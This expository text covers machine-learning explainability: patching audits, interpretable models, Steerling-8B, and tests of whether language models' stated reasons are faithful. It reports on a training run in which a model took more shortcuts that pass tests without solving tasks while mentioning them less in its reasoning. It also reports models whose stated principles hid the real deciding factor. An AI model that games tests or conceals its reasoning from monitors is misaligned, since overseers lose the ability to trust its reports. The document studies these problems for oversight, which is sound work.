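Auditors often patch one part of a network and use the measured effect to describe the whole mechanism. This can be very inaccurate when parts work together. Suppose a network has one part for late payments and another for a high balance, combined as in the earlier formula, Risk = 10 + 20L + 10M + 30LM. For an applicant with both, switching off the first part lowers the score from 70 to 20, and switching off only the second lowers it to 30. Adding these effects predicts a score of −20 with both parts off, but the actual score is 10.

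Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one part at a time generally can't reveal whether effects add up in this way. The difficulty is greater when the first part feeds the second, because changing the first then also changes what the second produces. They propose measuring four outputs:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(first changed) − Y(second changed) + Y(neither changed)

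When the auditor changes only one part, they hold the other at its original output. If T is zero, the effects add. In the loan example, T is 10 − 20 − 30 + 70 = 30.

They also proved how much single patches can miss in an idealised case where straight-line connections link the parts. With two parts, a cubic formula for the output has 10 coefficients, and single patches leave three dimensions of it undetermined. With five parts, it has 56 coefficients, and 40 dimensions remain undetermined. Real networks are less extreme, and in 185 runs of three language models, single patches never completely missed the interactions tested. But in 171 of those runs, patching both parts made the interaction they had predicted more than ten times more visible.

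They then measured T in GPT-2 small, an older language model whose mechanism for completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" is well studied. Some attention heads reduce attention to the repeated name, "John", and others copy the remaining name, "Mary". Changing a head of the first kind altered the effect of a head of the second kind by a median of 2.6% of that effect's typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17%. On average, reusing single-patch results would have done little harm. However, the test held the copying head's output fixed, so it doesn't show whether the first head changes what the second one copies. Using the formula to check whether effects add takes only two more runs of the model for each combination, so an auditor has little reason to assume that they do.

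### How many interventions a claim needs

A successful patch on one applicant's file doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in other files. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out how many interventions an auditor needs to establish a claim about a mechanism:

Average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim. D* is the average amount of information each intervention gives to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the two mechanisms are nearly alike, D* is tiny and the audit is long.

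Suppose an auditor claims that patching one part of the lender's network reverses the refusal in more than 90% of files, and accepts a 5% risk of error. The formula gives a minimum of about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90% roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

Researchers more often test many possible sets of attention heads on one batch of prompts and accept the results without further checks. This procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

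The number of interventions an auditor needs also depends on the kind of claim. To show that a small set of heads is enough to produce an answer, the auditor needs to find only one such set. He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims of this kind in seven language models, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. To show that no smaller set is enough, the auditor has to rule out every smaller set, and ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. By the same logic, a lender would find it much easier to show that its network's late-payment features were enough for a refusal than to show that nothing related to race contributed.

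Some important claims about a model's internal steps can be tested with few interventions. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but after He and colleagues removed a single pattern from the activations, the models refused at most 1.4%. Confirming that refusals depended on such a pattern took no more than 200 interventions per model.

An audit of one network may not apply to the next version. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. All ten were 91–99% accurate at completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Two runs needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The mechanism also changed within a single run. The share of prompts on which the best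 single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. A lender that retrains its model would have to repeat the audit even if the new version makes almost the same decisions.

### The case for readable models

No comparison would be needed if the displayed reason were part of the calculation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin expected any separate explanation to differ from the model in some cases. Rudin added that if one explanation in ten is wrong, a user who doesn't know which one has reason to doubt them all. Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, citing a short list of rules using age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about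 as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts.

The usual replies concern accuracy and scope. On accuracy, Rudin's case is strong for tabular data, and the income benchmark on which the Explainable Boosting Machine slightly outscored XGBoost supports it. An additive model therefore seems the better starting point for a lender that scores applicants on a few dozen recorded facts. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because a scan or a letter doesn't come as a short list of meaningful inputs. Something, usually a neural network, has to turn the pixels or words into facts such as "the bone is broken" before a readable formula can use them.

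### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its final answer from them. For example, it might score a knee X-ray for bone spurs and for narrowing of the joint, then calculate the severity of arthritis as a weighted sum of those two scores. A doctor who sees no bone spur can correct that score and rerun the last step. Training such a model requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer.

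Concept scores can contain information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a lender's network gives late payers a "late payments" score of 0.90 if they live in one district and 0.99 if they live in another. The last step multiplies this score by 100, so people in the second district get 9 extra points because of where they live. The display attributes all 99 of their points to late payments. A patching test on the score would still pass, because setting the score to zero would remove exactly 99 points. To catch the leak, the auditor would have to compare the scores of people with the same payment record in different districts.

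Leakage happens because training rewards accurate final answers, and extra information in the concept scores can improve them. One remedy is to train the last step on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that it never learns to use the small differences in those scores. This limits the model to the listed concepts. Designers of models that write text usually can't accept that limit, because no list covers everything a sentence might need. They add a second channel for whatever the list leaves out, but information can also bypass the named concepts through that channel.

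### Selecting words before classifying

Another design for text uses two networks. A selector picks a few words, and a classifier makes the decision from those words alone, so the display can show them as the reason.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way for the displayed reason to mislead. A selector could read a whole film review, classify it as positive or negative, and pass on the first word if it is positive or the first two if it is negative. The classifier would only have to count the words. Users would soon notice something odd about these reasons, but the selector's decision would be harder to detect if it passed on the three most positive or three most negative words in the review instead. The display would then look sensible, even though the decision was made by the selector, a network that nobody can interpret.

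They also tested two existing models of this type by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the prediction stayed the same, the selected words still changed 23% of the time in one model and 34% in the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate one, over 70% of these changes involved words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match patterns of selected words to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as by guessing. These results show that users who know exactly which words the classifier received still can't predict what the selector will choose, though they don't prove that either selector was passing on hidden decisions.

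### Interfaces that display internal concepts

Clarity, a chatbot that Guide Labs introduced in June 2026, shows users named concepts from inside its language model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) demonstrates it with a question about African fauna. A panel beside the answer lists concepts such as "Wildlife", and clicking a passage shows the concepts behind it. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one.

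The model underneath is Steerling-8B, which *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. It has about 33,700 named concepts and a larger number of unnamed ones. Just before the model chooses each word, it splits its internal state into parts, so that the score of every possible word is a sum:

Word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

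The sum is always exact, partly because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two terms leave over. It would still be exact if named concepts supplied only 2 points of a word's score of 10. A user needs to know how much of the score the named concepts account for, as well as which ranked highest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes training steps designed to reduce the model's reliance on the remainder, and reports that more of the prediction goes through concepts in larger models.

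The training also penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, to keep them from carrying the same information. This reduces leakage but can't rule it out, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if one takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second.

Guide Labs tested its concept names by first showing people lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called them incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The company's computer-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. The word lists came from the labelled training text, so these ratings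 show that the names suit the text, but not that the model's internal numbers have the same meaning.

The model also calculates its concept scores only at the end, after a large network has read the prompt, so the display can't show why that network detected "Wildlife" in it. This is the opaque selector problem again. The paper acknowledges this and limits its claims to particular questions about the output, not the whole network.

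Clarity's other panel shows passages from the training data that resemble the answer. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), published when the company released the model, said the model could trace any word it generates to its training data. But the later paper explains that the method finds similar passages and doesn't establish that they influenced the answer. A user who sees a passage under the heading "Training Data Attribution" could easily assume that it influenced the answer.

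The model's accuracy is within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This weakens the objection that readable parts make a language model useless, though it doesn't show that they have no effect on accuracy.

Being able to change a concept is more informative than seeing the list, because users can test whether the output depends on that concept. Plant and Guo asked the model to describe a computer scientist and got a description of a man. After they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that users could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. One changed description shows that the concept affects the words the model uses for people, but a model can avoid the word "he" and still rate women's applications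 lower. An employer could test for this by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex, and comparing its ratings with the concept active, with it suppressed, and with an unrelated concept suppressed instead.

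## Experiments on the reasons language models give for their answers

A lender that uses a language model can ask it for its reasons in ordinary words. Comparing those reasons with the model's internal steps, as Anthropic did when Claude explained how it added numbers, requires access to the model's internals. Most experiments on stated reasons need only the model's input and output text, so outsiders can run them on a commercial system. These experiments can show that a stated reason leaves out something important, but they can't confirm that it is complete.

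### What the user sees and how it relates to the answer

The user may see a rationale written after the answer, reasoning written before it, a summary of that reasoning, or a list of cited sources.

A rationale written after the answer can't have caused it. The model writes the rationale one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, continuing from the loan file and its own "refuse". A loan officer who saw the same file and someone else's refusal could write a similar rationale. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model has no access to information about how it made a prediction, so genuine introspection is unlikely. However, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, argue that the same network produces the decision and the explanation, so it could in principle simulate its own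 decision while explaining it.

Reasoning written before the answer is different, because the model uses it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They write the process as:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

A language model computes each token from the text so far and adds it to the end. Only the text carries over from one step to the next, so changing the text can change the answer.

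But the text doesn't have to describe the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, the program multiplies pairs of earlier numbers and adds the results: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Its written record shows only the sequence, not the multiplication and addition. A second program could calculate two numbers per step and write down only one of them. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead readers even though the program would still work correctly.

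Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation. Their argument supports a weaker claim, that the reasoning can be incomplete or that the model can use the text differently from how a person reads it. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens in practice. Their account also gives some reason for optimism, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a problem is too hard for one step, the model has to put some intermediate results in the text, where a reader may be able to recognise them.

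That protection is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in the underlying model and to some changes in network design. Developers want better text prediction for other reasons, so the trend will probably continue.

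### Adding a hint

Researchers can test a stated reason by adding a hint to the model's input and checking whether the reason mentions it. Suppose the lender's model reads a file and recommends approval. A researcher adds a line saying that a senior underwriter would refuse this applicant. The model now recommends refusal and gives a high card balance as the reason. The balance was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the change. The researcher repeats this with many files, keeps those in which the hint changed the answer, and counts how many of the stated reasons mention the underwriter.

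Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues in this way in 2023. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the approach to models that reason at length before answering. Levy and colleagues cite the 2023 work among several studies in which a model's written reasoning left out factors that had affected its answer.

The count of omitted hints needs a correction for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model refuses an applicant in 20% of runs without the underwriter's hint and 80% with it. About 20 of every 80 refusals with the hint would probably have happened anyway, so a model that reported its reasons perfectly would mention the hint in only about 75% of them. A researcher who ran each file once would wrongly count the other 25% as omissions. Running each file many times, with and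 without the hint, gives an estimate of how many omissions to expect from such a model.

A more basic problem is that newer models follow such hints less often, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If the model ignores the underwriter's opinion, the test has no influence to look for in the model's stated reason, though the model could still omit other influences. A planted hint is also conspicuous, so a model that reliably mentions an underwriter's opinion might not mention the applicant's postcode. A hint test can therefore provide good evidence that a model omits some influences, but a good result applies mainly to hints like the one the researcher planted.

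### Changing what the model calls important

A second test changes the input words that a model gives as the reason for its answer. If the explanation is accurate, the answer should change too.

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with a CV. They asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and the model answered no. They then asked it to change at most five words of the CV so that it would answer yes, and it replaced the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited CV in a new session, it answered yes, so the edit passed as an explanation of the first answer. They used a new session because the model might answer yes just to comply if the request for a "yes" were still in the conversation.

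The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model listed the words it needed for its answer, and the researchers blanked out those words. In the other, the model blanked out the words itself. An explanation of either kind passed if the model could no longer answer. The prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, so the model didn't have to guess.

The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The largest Llama 2 model's edits passed the faithfulness test on film reviews but not on the other three tasks. Its lists of important words passed on two of those three tasks but not on film reviews. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the most faithful kind of explanation was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blanked-out text for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general.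 These models are now old, so the rankings matter less than the finding that a kind of explanation could be faithful on one task and not on another.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Like any counterfactual explanation, the edited CV shows one change that was enough to reverse the rejection, but that change may not reveal the main reason for it. A model that blanked out an entire review would pass without identifying which words mattered, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen. They also note that a model could pass by imitating people well in both steps. If it correctly predicts what a human recruiter would reject and what edit would satisfy that recruiter, its answers will be consistent even if they don't reflect how it works.

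A failed test can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that unnatural text can make it refuse to answer. A model may also keep calling a review positive after all the positive words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. They accept that this last case can count as evidence against the explanation, since the answer didn't depend on the words the model listed. The comma example doesn't show this, so a researcher could allow for that kind of sensitivity by making equally small edits to words the model didn't list. If those edits change the answer in 15% of cases and edits to the listed words change it in 20%, the listed words affect the answer only slightly more than the others do.

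### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues reason that if an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They tested this in February 2026 on 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The questions came from seven public datasets. Six asked for yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The researchers paired each question with a similar one. They handled the dilemmas separately, but in the other six datasets each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two facts, such as two patients who differed only in age. Using real records avoided the odd combinations that can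 arise when researchers or models invent the changes. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

The model under test answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then acted as observers. Each saw the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicted how the model would answer the second question. Each observer made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers compared both predictions with the model's real answer and calculated what they call the normalised simulatability gain:

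Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10/30, or about 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions with the explanation, and a negative gain would mean that the explanation made predictions less accurate.

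Explanations raised observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of observers' errors that the explanations eliminated, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The result also held when the researchers used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

The gain ranged from 6.0% for the dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations made no detectable difference or made predictions worse. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family and tended to do better within Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

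Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers were partly random. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to measure how well an observer could do by always predicting the most common answer. That observer's gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

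### When the explanation misleads every observer

Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which left all five observers with the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for frontier models. The table gives the rates for two models from each family, one smaller and one larger or more capable.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger or more capable model |
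|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (GPT-5 nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

Most of the improvement is between the very small models and the rest. In two of the three commercial families, the more capable model is only slightly better, and in the third it is worse. A rate of 7% is about one pair in 14, which is a lot for a lender that sends thousands of explanations.

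In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the vehicle would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

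This looks like a model hiding a bias behind a neutral principle, which wasn't the general pattern. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. That seems a reasonable reading of the averages, but explanations may still hide a bias in cases that resemble the dilemma.

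### Whether models know their own reasons

A model's explanation could help observers even if it contains no self-knowledge. For example, if a model predicts heart disease, any competent writer would mention the patient's chest pain, and that writer's explanation might help just as much as the model's own. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

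The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This is evidence that a model has more access to its reasons than an outsider does. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and could still read. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

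GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, while explanations from other families gave 31.7%. In every family, explanations from other families gave about 88% or more of the benefit, so most of the predictive value didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The test therefore gives only modest support for the idea that models can report on their own workings. The explanations may still be faithful, because models trained on similar text may well make decisions in similar ways, and another model's explanation can be correct.

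The experiment also covered only choices between two answers, not long free-form responses. Stronger observers might have learned more from the explanations or needed them less. The models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how the results would apply to a model trying to conceal something.

### How an explanation can help on average and omit the deciding factor

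The positive result and the hint tests are compatible because they cover different cases. The prediction test averages over ordinary differences between people. A hint test selects cases where one particular influence changed the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone with two or more late payments, and anyone from a certain district with one. It refuses an applicant from that district who has one late payment, and gives "a recent late payment" as the reason. A researcher then finds ten similar people whom the model approves. Eight live in the same district and have no late payments. The other two have one late payment and live elsewhere.

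Suppose an observer without the explanation predicts five of the ten correctly. With the explanation, the observer correctly predicts approval for the eight people with no late payments and wrongly predicts refusal for the other two. Accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, a normalised gain of 60%, which is higher than any model's overall gain in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Yet the explanation leaves out the district, even though this applicant would have got the loan with the same payment record at a different address.

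The score depends on the mix of cases. If all ten people had differed only in where they lived, the same explanation would have led to ten wrong predictions. A lender worried about postcodes should therefore test pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and report that result separately, because an overall gain would hide the problem if few test pairs differed that way.

Even when the factors are well balanced, the average hides harm to individual predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanations could have corrected ten predictions in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected 17 and spoiled seven. A developer choosing between models may care mainly about the net gain of ten. The seven spoiled predictions matter more to an applicant deciding what to fix, who has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it helps or misleads.

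### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers could try to improve a model's written reasoning by penalising the model whenever that reasoning reveals bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

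Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 original shortcuts. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful.

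The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, but Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was no longer visible in this way. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The explanation changed more than the behaviour it was supposed to reveal, as also happened when Dembinsky and colleagues penalised heat maps.

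Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding direct penalties is sensible, but it may not be enough. OpenAI found that models can get better at controlling what their reasoning contains when they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or on text that other models wrote. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious becomes weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

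### Summaries of the reasoning

Google could discover the problem because it had both the full reasoning and the solutions. Users often can't get the full reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, the company explains that it removed Gemini's raw reasoning from the service that programmers build on and offered experimental summaries instead. Developers had complained when the raw reasoning also disappeared from AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models. The company concedes that raw reasoning could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more of their work in those steps. It also describes an encrypted version that developers can't read but can pass back in later turns so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

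A summary can fail by omitting or distorting part of the full reasoning, or by accurately summarising reasoning that was itself incomplete. Suppose a hint changes the model's answer in 100 loan files, after correcting for chance. The hint appears in the full reasoning for 80 of them and in the summary for only 50 of those 80, so users would see its influence in half the cases. An outsider who tested only the summaries could measure that rate, but couldn't tell that the summariser introduced 30 of the 50 omissions. Finding that out requires access to the full reasoning, which for a closed commercial model is usually limited to the company and any auditor it has admitted.

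A similar problem arises when a language model turns a contribution display into sentences. Herrewijnen and colleagues think this use is promising because most people find a sentence easier to understand than a chart, but they warn that the model may leave out parts of the explanation or invent causes. For the first applicant in the loan example, whose bars were +12, +6 and −2, a model might write that late payments "show poor money management", which isn't in the scoring formula, or list income as a reason for refusal although it counted in the applicant's favour. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the format and adding a checking step. Checking should work better here than for free-form reasoning, because software can compare the inputs, signs and order in the sentence with the original numbers.

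### Cited sources

A citation in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the model used the cited document. The system may have found the document after writing the answer, or retrieved it beforehand but not needed it. Guide Labs' panel of similar training passages has the same ambiguity. A reader can still open the cited document and check whether it supports the claim, which is often all they need.

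A researcher can test whether an answer depended on the source it cites by changing the source and asking the question again. Suppose a benefits adviser's chatbot gives 30 days as the deadline for an appeal and cites an official leaflet. The researcher changes "30 days" to "45 days" in the chatbot's copy of the leaflet. If the new answer is 45 days, the answer depended on the leaflet. If it is still 30 days, the model may have relied on its training or on another document that gives the same deadline.

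Deleting the leaflet is a less informative test, because the answer might stay the same if a second document contains the same fact, even if the model first took it from the leaflet. Changing the deadline in every retrieved document, and then in one at a time, helps distinguish this case from one where the model never used the leaflet. The researcher should also repeat each version several times, since the answer may vary by chance.

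The difference matters most when the source changes. If the government extends the deadline to 45 days and the adviser updates the leaflet, a chatbot that relies on its training will keep giving the deadline as 30 days and may still cite the leaflet. Anyone who opens the link will see the mistake, but someone who takes the citation as proof that the answer came from the leaflet has no reason to open it and may give up on an appeal that is still possible.

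## Studies of whether readers understand the display

People can misread an accurate display, for example by taking a citation as proof of where an answer came from. Displays that show how much each input contributed to a decision can lead to similar mistakes. Researchers look for these mistakes with interviews, which can reveal how people reason about a display, surveys, which record what people think of it, and comprehension tests. Only the tests can measure how often people read a display correctly, but much of the evidence from workplaces consists of opinions.

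### What professionals say

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Everyone saw the same patient's risk explained by SHAP bars, a table of counterfactuals and a two-part rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bars first, and many said they could understand them at a glance.

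People could like the bars without knowing what they measured. Seven were confused about the values, and several found the axis labels and units unclear until an interviewer briefly explained them. Six thought the rows of the counterfactual table were measurements taken over time, when each row was a separate "what if" case.

The interviewers didn't test whether their explanation was enough. One cardiologist said the bars would help them set medication doses and prompt them to check for anaemia, but a bar doesn't show how treating a blood value would affect the patient. Another liked the display because the largest bar was the one they would have guessed, so they were judging whether it was plausible.

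In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan that had started using software to plan shifts. Only 82 viewed the SHAP explanations at least once per scheduling cycle, but 122 said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, so at least 40 of those 122 viewed them less often than that or not at all. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied, though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they measured viewing and did not measure comprehension.

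That gap matters because SHAP explained only the model that predicts how much work each nurse can take on. A separate program then assigned the shifts, taking into account staffing rules, preferences and fairness between nurses. A nurse might see a large bar for fatigue when the real reason for a night shift was that the ward needed someone with a particular qualification. Yet one manager described showing the SHAP explanation to nurses who questioned an assignment, and 100 nurses said the explanations helped them find ways to improve their scheduling priority, although no test checked how many of those ideas were right.

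### Answers the display doesn't contain

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) watched nine people without machine-learning training try to interpret a neural network's score of 31 for Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP bars, a counterfactual, and a set of curves that each showed how Alex's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed. They studied the displays one at a time and answered four questions about each.

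No display contained the answers to all four questions. The table shows how many of the nine people worked out an answer from a display that didn't have enough information for one.

| Question | Bars | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most to this score? | Answer shown | 7 | 9 |
| Did this input's current value help or hurt? | Answer shown | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answer shown |
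| What change would bring the score to 50? | 3 | Answer shown | Answer shown |

The participants generally read the display correctly, but their assumptions about what else it meant led to mistakes. One person reasoned that inputs with negative bars must be too low and should go up. But a bar doesn't show which way the score will move if the input changes, as the two income models with the same +10 bar showed. Another person thought the input with the steepest curve had affected Alex most. A steep curve means that changing the input would change the score a lot, but the current value might still have contributed little compared with the average applicant's.

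The researchers call these explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details that they hide. When the researchers showed all three displays together, so that every answer was available somewhere, participants tended to stick with a favourite. One participant had ranked the inputs from the curves, and when the bars seemed to agree, took this as confirmation that curves could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the bars and ignored them.

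The participants then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart. They got the information they wanted more easily, but often kept their earlier misunderstanding because the chatbot never told them that the first chart couldn't answer the question. Nine interviews are enough to show that people make these mistakes and to suggest why, but not to show how common the mistakes are.

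### Stating the limits and adding a second chart

The same researchers next tested two remedies online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either bars or curves for two sample applicants, and there were three groups for each display. The first group saw only the chart and a short note on what it showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when the chart couldn't be used to answer a question and why. The third group's chatbot also supplied a chart that could. The researchers call this full version the Explanation Navigator. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant.

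Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer to those six.

| Display | Chart only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Together, the two remedies had a large effect, raising the success rate by 37 percentage points for bars and 44 for curves. The second chart accounted for 16 of those points for bars and 26 for curves.

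People learned to tell questions that the display could answer from those it could not, rather than simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. Simply choosing it more often should have lowered their accuracy on the four questions that the display could answer, but accuracy on those questions rose. In the bar groups, it was 67.6% with the chart alone, 79.2% with the limits stated and 80.4% with both remedies. The curve group with both remedies also improved, by 13.4 points.

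Extra practice may explain part of the gain over the chart alone, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. It can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, whose times were within half a minute of each other. No group got a second chart without a statement of limits, so the evidence that extra charts alone don't work still comes from the nine interviews. Participants took the test immediately after the practice, and nobody checked what they remembered later.

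Even with both remedies, people missed the limits of the display in more than a third of cases. People who saw the bars with only a statement of those limits added rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw the bars alone, although the bars were the same and the first group understood them better. A company that chose its display by satisfaction scores might therefore remove the warning that helped people understand it.

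### Easy displays and confident mistakes

In an earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether displays that people find easy are also safer. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple and the explanations matched them exactly, so the mistakes came from the readers. For each explanation, people judged whether two statements were "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

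The bars in this study showed how important each input was to the model overall, not how much it contributed to one person's result. The prediction map showed how one person's result would change as two inputs varied. The figures marked "about" are estimates derived from the study's regression results.

| Explanation | Right when it could settle the statement | Right when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
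| Prediction map | 85% | about 24% |
| Bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's own formula or tree | 50% | about 27% |

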